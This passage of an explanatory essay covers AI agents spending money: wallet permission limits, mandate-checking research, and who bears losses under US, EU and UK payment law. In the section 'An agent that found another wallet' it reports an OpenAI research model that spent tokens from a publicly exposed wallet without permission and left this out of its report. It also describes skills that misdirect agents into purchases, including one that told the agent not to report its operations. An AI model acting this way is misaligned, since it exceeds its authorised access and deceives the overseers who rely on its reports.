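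ERC-7715, a draft standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, lets an application ask a wallet for a permission with limits attached. The wallet shows the request on its own screen, where the user agrees to it before the agent starts to spend. Small programs on the blockchain then check each payment against the limits and cancel any that breaks them. The limits can cap the total or daily amount, fix the recipient, and set start and end dates. A skill can't make the agent exceed these limits, because the agent doesn't do the checking. But each limit has to be added to the permission separately, and the blockchain enforces only those that were added.

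The table compares what the designs can fix, provided that whoever sets up the permission fills in the relevant limits.

| Design | Payee | Amount | Time | Purpose | Where the user agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | No | No | A session, or until a set expiry | The kind of action only | At a prompt when the skill tries something sensitive |
| Link's one-time card | Yes | Yes | One use | No, although the user sees the agent's explanation | In Link, before each purchase |
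| ERC-7715 permission | Yes | Yes, in total or per period | Yes | No | On the wallet's screen, before the agent starts |
| AP2, user present | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes | One particular cart | On the trusted surface, once the cart is final |
| AP2, user absent | A list of sellers | A range | Yes | Conditions on the cart | On the trusted surface, before the agent shops |

### A $100 purchase and a $3,000 permission

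Suppose a user wants an agent to make one purchase of up to $100, from one shop, today. The wallet offers a ready-made permission to spend $100 a day for 30 days, with no named payee. The user sees "$100", which matches the limit they had in mind, and approves. The agent can now pay anyone, up to a total of 30 × $100 = $3,000.

The blockchain will enforce this permission faithfully, and no payment within it will set off an alarm. Correcting one or two of its terms helps only partly:

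| Permission | Most that could leave the wallet |
|---|---|
| Any payee, $100 a day, 30 days | $3,000, to anyone |
| The shop only, $100 a day, 30 days | $3,000, to the shop |
| Any payee, $100 in total, 30 days | $100, to anyone, at any time in the 30 days |
| Any payee, $100 in total, today | $100, to anyone, today |
| The shop only, $100 in total, 30 days | $100, to the shop, perhaps weeks late |
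| The shop only, $100 in total, today | $100, to the shop, today |

Only the last permission stays within what the user meant. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the University of Notre Dame, proves the general rule. It treats a mandate as a set of permitted payees Y, a cap κ on the total, and a period from t₀ to t₁, for a given token on a given blockchain. For each object that a wallet signs, it then works out every series of payments that anyone holding the object could cause. If R is the set of people who could receive money, A the most they could receive in total, and f and l the first and last moments at which a payment could happen, the object is safe when

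R ⊆ Y, A ≤ κ, and t₀ ≤ f ≤ l ≤ t₁,

and the token and blockchain also match. For a daily allowance, A is the daily amount multiplied by the number of daily periods that the permission touches. In the example, R is everyone instead of one shop, A is $3,000 instead of $100, and l is a month away instead of tonight, so the permission fails all three conditions. (If the 30 days start partway through a daily period, they touch 31 periods, and A is $3,100.)

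All three limits are necessary. If the object doesn't fix the recipient, its holder can pay someone outside Y. If it doesn't cap the total, the holder can repeat or enlarge payments until they exceed κ, provided the wallet contains enough. If it doesn't restrict the time of payment, the holder can pay too early or too late. The proof that the three limits are also sufficient assumes that the programs on the blockchain work as their published code specifies.

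The date on a wallet's approval screen may not limit when the money can be spent. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription for at most $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a common type of approval that shows the right shop, amount, token and date, but the date limits only when someone can register the approval on the blockchain. Once registered, the approval lasts until the user revokes it or someone spends the money, and the shop, or a thief with the shop's key, can send the $25 to any address. The paper suggests a more truthful label: "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

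The researchers built a checker called Closure, which applies the rule before the wallet signs. They tested it on 2,130 generated objects, 1,680 of which allowed some payment outside the mandate. Of those 1,680, 265 passed both a check of the displayed fields and expiry date and a check against a list of approved addresses. Simulating the intended payment, another common safeguard, missed half of the 1,680 because it tests only what the agent plans to do, not what else the signature allows. Closure rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. In a separate test purchase, it refused a 26 USDC charge from the approved shop because the mandate allowed only 25 USDC, although the payment software's own limit was 40.

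These results show how well the checks work on known kinds of fault and include no estimate of how often real wallets sign such objects. Closure also needs a correct mandate to compare with. Somebody has to translate "the coffee shop" into a blockchain address and "$25" into units of a token, and few users could spot an error in either translation.

### One payment for one order

A permission can satisfy all three conditions and still allow something the user did not intend. If it allows the shop $100 in total today, the shop could take two payments of $50, or charge $100 for a different order. The same Notre Dame researchers use a stricter standard in *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), also from November. In that paper, a mandate covers one payment of an exact amount for one order, and the "authority gap" is everything a signature allows beyond that.

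The paper compares 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of limit: the payee, the size of each payment, the total, the expiry date, who may submit the payment, the order, the blockchain, any authority left over afterwards, and revocation. In 31,800 trials on local copies of contract code, every result matched the researchers' predictions. The usual method for x402, the protocol that lets software pay websites, fixes the payee, amount and expiry, but not the order or who may submit the payment.

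This gap is common in real payments. The researchers sampled 26,653 signed USDC payments on Base between May and November 2026, and 98.7% could have been submitted by anyone who held the payment's signature. That person could have delayed the payment or presented it to the merchant as payment for another order at the same price, but could not have redirected the money or increased the amount. The median payment was about half a cent and most signatures would have expired within minutes, so the likely loss on each was tiny. The study measured exposure and did not look for misuse.

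To close the gap, the researchers wrote MandateLock, a program that receives the payment on the blockchain and checks it against the signed terms, including the order and who submitted it. It then immediately forwards the money to the merchant. In their tests, it rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. It raises the cost of processing a payment from $0.00072 to $0.00090. The increase is trivial for a $100 purchase, but it takes the cost from 13% to 16% of the median payment in the sample.

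MandateLock enforces payments better but can make it harder for users to understand what they are consenting to. The money goes through MandateLock, so a standard wallet shows MandateLock's address as the recipient. When the researchers tried this in MetaMask, the approval screen named neither the shop nor the order. Wallets could fix this by reading the signed terms and displaying the shop, as the researchers recommend. Until they do, a user who has learned to check the recipient may refuse the safer payment or stop checking recipients.

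### An agent that found another wallet

All these limits apply to a particular card, wallet or mandate, so they don't restrict money that an agent obtains elsewhere. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes such a case, based on OpenAI's own account. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to run it on a test version of Ethereum. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free test tokens, it found an account whose recovery phrase was public and used that account to pay the fees.

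The tokens had little real-world value, so the loss was small, but the model's reasoning is more worrying. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission, then decided that the public phrase and the tokens' lack of cash value made the spending acceptable. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit three months later. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI concluded a model can act on its own guess that nobody will be harmed, treating that guess as a substitute for the owner's consent.

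A cap of zero on the developer's own wallet would not have prevented this. OpenAI responded by restricting internet access in similar tests and monitoring all of the model's activity. These measures apply to the agent's surroundings rather than to a single source of money. For an ordinary user, a one-time card limits an agent's spending only if the agent can't access the card saved in the browser.

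### Blocked purchases and small losses

Limits that protect a careless user can also block actions the user wants. SkillGuard lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole drop came from one agent, Codex, which fell from 97.6% to 78.0%, probably because the manifests left out capabilities that some tasks needed. Codex also took nearly twice as long on average. Payment limits can block legitimate purchases in the same way. A $100 cap blocks a $96 coat if delivery costs $6, and a one-day time limit blocks it if the shop's website is down until the next day.

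Fixing the payee is the most awkward of the three limits, because many people use a shopping agent to find out which shop to buy from. Someone who wants the cheapest flight can't name the airline in advance. It makes more sense to let the agent search without the power to pay, then ask the user to approve the shop and price it finds. Link and AP2's user-present mode both work this way. This interrupts the user once per purchase, which is reasonable for a flight but not for 200 searches at a cent each.

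Setting up the limits also takes work. Skill authors would have to write accurate manifests, and wallet companies would have to keep reliable lists of merchants' addresses. Users would have to choose a cap, a payee and an end date, or accept the wallet's defaults. The $3,000 example shows how much a default can matter. The safest default for a single purchase would be a permission that covers only the amount in the request and expires the same day. A user who needs more can approve another permission.

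When payments are too small to approve one by one, a cap on total spending may be the only practical limit, but it still allows many small losses. At the median price in the Base sample, a cap of $5 a day would allow about 900 payments a day and up to $150 of spending a month. A skill could send those payments to a worthless service without exceeding the cap, and the user might notice only when the wallet needed topping up again.

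## Who bears the loss when a user says they never agreed

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare research databases, and the agent follows instructions in an installed skill to sign up for one at $200 a year. The seller is a real company, no spending limit blocked the payment, and the user notices the charge a week later. The user's chance of getting the money back depends heavily on how the agent paid. In the United States, different laws cover debit cards and credit cards, and often neither covers a payment in stablecoins (tokens such as USDC that are meant to hold a steady value).

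Under both card laws, liability depends on whether whoever made the payment had authority to. This is a lower standard than informed consent, because a person can have authority to pay without the account holder knowing the amount or the payee.

### Debit cards and furnished access

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, known as Regulation E, cover debit card payments and most other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

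The bank then bears most of the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) says the customer's liability is usually limited to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. The $500 limit applies to customers who take more than two business days to report a card or code after learning it was lost or stolen, and only charges made after those two days can raise their liability above $50. A single $200 charge made before the two days ended would cost the customer at most $50.

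But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes these rules, defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account, so a banking password counts.

The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. Someone who lends a nephew a debit card for $40 of groceries is liable for all of it if the nephew spends $200. This is reasonable because the cardholder chose the nephew and the bank couldn't have known about the $40 limit. It is less reasonable for an agent with skills, because the user chose the agent but may never have read the instruction that made it pay.

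The commentary does, however, count transfers as unauthorised when access was obtained through fraud or robbery. People whose bank passwords were copied by ClawHavoc's malware would have a strong claim on this basis. The user in the $200 case has a weaker claim, and the bank could also argue that a subscription in the user's name is a benefit to them.

### Whether an agent or a publisher is a "person"

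Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a language model is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is the user's tool, like a browser, so the user initiated the transfer. It could also argue that if the user gave a card or password to the service of the company that runs the agent, the exclusion applies and the user bears the loss. This second argument works poorly for OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own machine, so there may be no company that received the card.

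The skill's publisher is a person in the legal sense, but the user did not give the publisher the card. If a bundled script sends the card number to the publisher, who then charges it, the transfer should count as unauthorised. If the publisher only wrote "complete the checkout" and the agent used a saved card, the bank can argue that the publisher did not initiate the payment. The user therefore has a stronger case when a script steals the card number (a Trojan horse) than when written instructions misdirect the agent (a confused deputy).

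Lawyers disagree about how far existing law settles who bears the loss. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes disputes between users and their banks as "largely settled". In the firm's view, users who share their credentials with a person or an AI must bear the consequences, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious and writes that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. By contrast, Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that purchases by agents could dramatically increase what banks owe.

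No court has ruled on the question, according to State of AI, and Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Goodwin is therefore predicting how settled law about human helpers would apply to software. The prediction is strong for someone who typed a bank password into an agent's settings, but much weaker for a card that the user saved in a browser years ago, because "furnished" implies that the user did something to hand it over. If such a case reached court, the bank would have to prove under the Act that the transfer was authorised.

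Users may sometimes have a claim against a payment service instead of their bank. OBA (2022), a bankers' association, explains the CFPB's December 2021 answers about payment apps. Under those answers, an app can itself have Regulation E duties if it issues its own login, moves money from an account held elsewhere, and has no agreement with the account's bank. A wallet service for agents that draws on a user's bank account might fit that description, though the CFPB wrote the answers for apps that people operate themselves.

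### What the banks' terms add

Several large American banks have restricted AI agents without waiting for the question of liability to be settled. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that both banks joined JPMorgan Chase in October in limiting what agents can do in customers' accounts. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America said its restriction would last while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also said that a human should approve money leaving an account. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) also names Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab among the firms restricting agents.

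The banks have also changed their terms for customers who use agents anyway. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, describes Citi's new terms, which treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even after someone has hacked it. Under Regulation E, a theft through a hacked agent would often be unauthorised.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The clause itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is firmer and deems such requests authorised by the customer "without further verification". Customers accepted the change by continuing to use the bank's online services after 24 November. This is a poor way to obtain consent, since a customer could accept the clause by checking a balance.

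The Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so if a transfer is unauthorised under the Act, the bank must honour the limits on the customer's liability regardless of its own terms. Those terms can still discourage customers from making a claim. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) also requires binding arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, so courts may get few chances to decide how the exclusion applies to agents.

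PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair.

Agent makers and skill hubs accept less responsibility than banks, and no law like Regulation E clearly overrides their terms. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that supplies software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for damage. OpenClaw also does not guarantee skills that pass ClawHub's scans. A user could try to sue the skill's publisher, but may first have to find out who owns a GitHub account opened two weeks before the skill appeared.

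### Credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, which govern credit cards, the user is worse off on authority but better off on almost everything else. According to Goodwin's alert, reposted on Mondaq, a credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for the cardholder. An agent that checks out from the user's signed-in account with the user's card looks very much as though it may act for the user.

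But the user can also dispute a purchase, whether they or the agent made it, on the ground that they did not accept the goods or services or did not receive them as agreed. A user who cancels the $200 subscription at once, without opening the database, has a reasonable argument that they never accepted it. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer can't collect the disputed amount while it investigates.

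Card networks also have their own dispute rules for credit and debit cards, which let an issuer take a payment back from the merchant's bank (a chargeback). FBT Gibbons expects such private rules to decide how agents' purchases are classified and disputed long before any court does. A signed mandate would be useful evidence in a dispute because it would show whether the user had agreed to a $200 subscription or only to a search. Without one, a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the user asked for, a problem raised at a bankers' conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

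American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by AI agents, which is more than the law requires. According to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, the promise covers only agents registered with American Express, and these receive their own payment credentials. An OpenClaw agent that finds an American Express card in the browser would presumably not qualify, although its user would need the protection more.

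The seller may have obligations too. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 federal law, requires online sellers to get express informed consent before charging for a subscription that renews automatically. A click by an agent sent to compare prices is weak evidence of such consent. But only the authorities can enforce this law, as the FTC enforced an older one in its cases over in-app purchases, so it doesn't give the user a quick refund.

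### Stablecoins

A stablecoin payment has no card issuer that can reverse it, so a refund depends on the recipient. The company that issues the token may be able to freeze it at an address, usually when a court or the police ask it to, but it doesn't judge whether a customer wanted a subscription.

It is also unclear whether Regulation E covers such payments. A federal court in New York ruled in 2023 that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, in a case against Uphold, a platform that held customers' coins. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to interpret the Act as covering stablecoin accounts more generally, then withdrew the proposal that May. Even the broader reading applies only when a company holds the user's account. If the private key is on the user's own machine, the user can ask only the seller for a refund.

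The CBA warns that new ways of paying, designed for agents, may come with fewer protections than cards. The $200 subscription shows how large the difference can be under American law:

| How the agent paid | What decides whether the payment was authorised | User's loss if it was unauthorised | User's loss if it was authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | Actual authority, and whether the user furnished the card or code | At most $50, if reported promptly | $200, unless the seller or the card network's rules provide a refund |
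| Credit card | Actual, implied or apparent authority | At most $50 | $0 if the user successfully disputes the purchase as not accepted; otherwise $200 |
| Stablecoin, from the user's own wallet | For refunds, it makes no practical difference | $200, unless the recipient returns it | $200, unless the seller returns it |

A seller that wants to keep its customers may well refund all three. The user's legal rights matter most when the seller refuses or has disappeared, which is also when paying by stablecoin is worst for the user.

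### The European Union

EU law comes closer to requiring consent to each payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is unauthorised if the payer did not consent to it in the form agreed with the bank. For most online payments, the bank must also apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

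Authentication for an internet payment must be linked to a specific amount and payee. The bank shows the customer both, and the resulting code works for no other amount or payee. If a user approves €20 to a bookshop, a skill can't use the approval to pay a database company €200. But the rule doesn't cover the purpose of the payment, and it doesn't help a user who approves the €200 without looking. An agent with access to the user's messages and password might also complete the check itself, as fraudulent Android apps did with one-time codes.

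Standing permissions for agents fit this system badly. Banks may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100 in total. They may also skip it for payees the customer has listed as trusted, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. If the customer authenticates an agreement with a merchant at the start, that merchant can charge varying amounts later. None of these exceptions suits an agent that chooses both the seller and the price. Freshfields (2026) notes that payment companies still have to work out how to verify an agent and check that its payments match the payer's instructions.

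If a customer did not authorise a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The bank's record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. Banks will probably argue that giving an agent a password is grossly negligent, though this argument looks weaker for a saved card.

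EU consumers can also avoid the question of authorisation, because they can usually withdraw from an online contract within 14 days without giving a reason. The user who noticed the subscription after a week could cancel it, though they may have to pay for the days already supplied. For some digital content, users can lose this right if they agreed to immediate access. The seller must honour the right however the agent paid, so it is one of the few protections that also cover stablecoin payments.

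The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which negotiators provisionally agreed on in November 2025 and which will apply only after a transition period. The Fine Print (2026), a lawyer's blog, points out that technical service providers will be liable for direct losses, up to the value of each affected transaction, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. The definition covers companies that support payments without holding the money and may extend beyond purely technical services, so it could include some agent makers and wallet services. But they wouldn't be liable under this rule if an agent misunderstood its user and then obtained a properly authenticated payment.

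### The United Kingdom

Britain kept most of the PSD2 rules after leaving the EU. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who sets an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user has not specifically authorised any one payment, so it is unclear which payments would be unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators may split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within set limits. This would give standing permissions a legal form. It would also make authorisation depend on how the limits are worded, since a useless £90 subscription would fall within the budget.

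The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has moved gradually towards new rules. In March 2026 it said it would consider whether regulation needs to change for agent payments, which Payment Expert (2026) called its most concrete commitment so far. A review published in July recommended work on permissions, authentication and consumer control, and Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that redress was among consumers' central concerns. By October the FCA was planning a framework covering delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

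The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November, with expectations for financial firms and technology companies. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept its payments and what liabilities that could create. A company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. These expectations are useful to firms, but they don't establish who will refund the customer's £200.

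Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* observes that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI, and asks who should bear the loss when they do. A customer whose agent paid a false invoice they never saw was not tricked in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether the rule covers them. It would be odd to protect people who were fooled themselves but not people whose agent was fooled, and regulators could settle the question with a short amendment.

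### Whether providers should pay

A New York enforcement attorney argued at the November bankers' conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. There are good reasons to agree. The agent's maker can test how it responds to a skill that tells it to buy something, and can block the purchase or have the agent ask first. The user can do little except read prompts, and even the most careful group in Yan's experiment let through 40% of the overreach. A provider can also spread the cost of rare losses across all its customers, and having to pay for mistakes gives it a reason to prevent them. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes the related point that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". A user who gives an agent a budget has not approved each choice it makes.

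The main argument against making providers guarantee refunds is cost. Suppose that one $200 purchase in 500 ends in a full refund that the provider can't recover from the seller. The provider would need about 40 cents more per purchase to cover it, which is tolerable. But a guaranteed refund would also attract claims from people who wanted the item and later regretted the price. They could easily say, in the words of Lande's subtitle, "The AI Bought That, Not Me!" Each claim also takes staff time to investigate, which makes refunds impractical for payments of half a cent. Providers might respond by charging more, requiring approval for every purchase, or closing the service. American banks have already shut agents out of accounts while liability is uncertain, though they were probably also worried about losing deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

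It is also unclear which provider should pay. Worldpay, a payment company, considers the division of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. When a skill is involved, its publisher and the hub could also be liable. Volunteers write many skills and earn nothing from them, so holding publishers fully liable would drive out careful authors as well as careless ones, and it would not deter thieves.

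These objections are strongest against a duty to refund every purchase the user regrets. They are much weaker against a duty to refund payments over a limit the service promised to enforce, because the service could have blocked those payments and its records should show that it didn't. This narrower duty would cover the $200 subscription if the user had set a limit of $50 or had allowed no purchases. If the user had set no limit, someone would still have to decide what "compare research databases" gave the agent permission to do.

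According to Chargeflow, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, and said that audit trails show what really happened. Many skills leave no such trail outside the user's own machine, and AgentWallet instructed the agent not to report successful operations.
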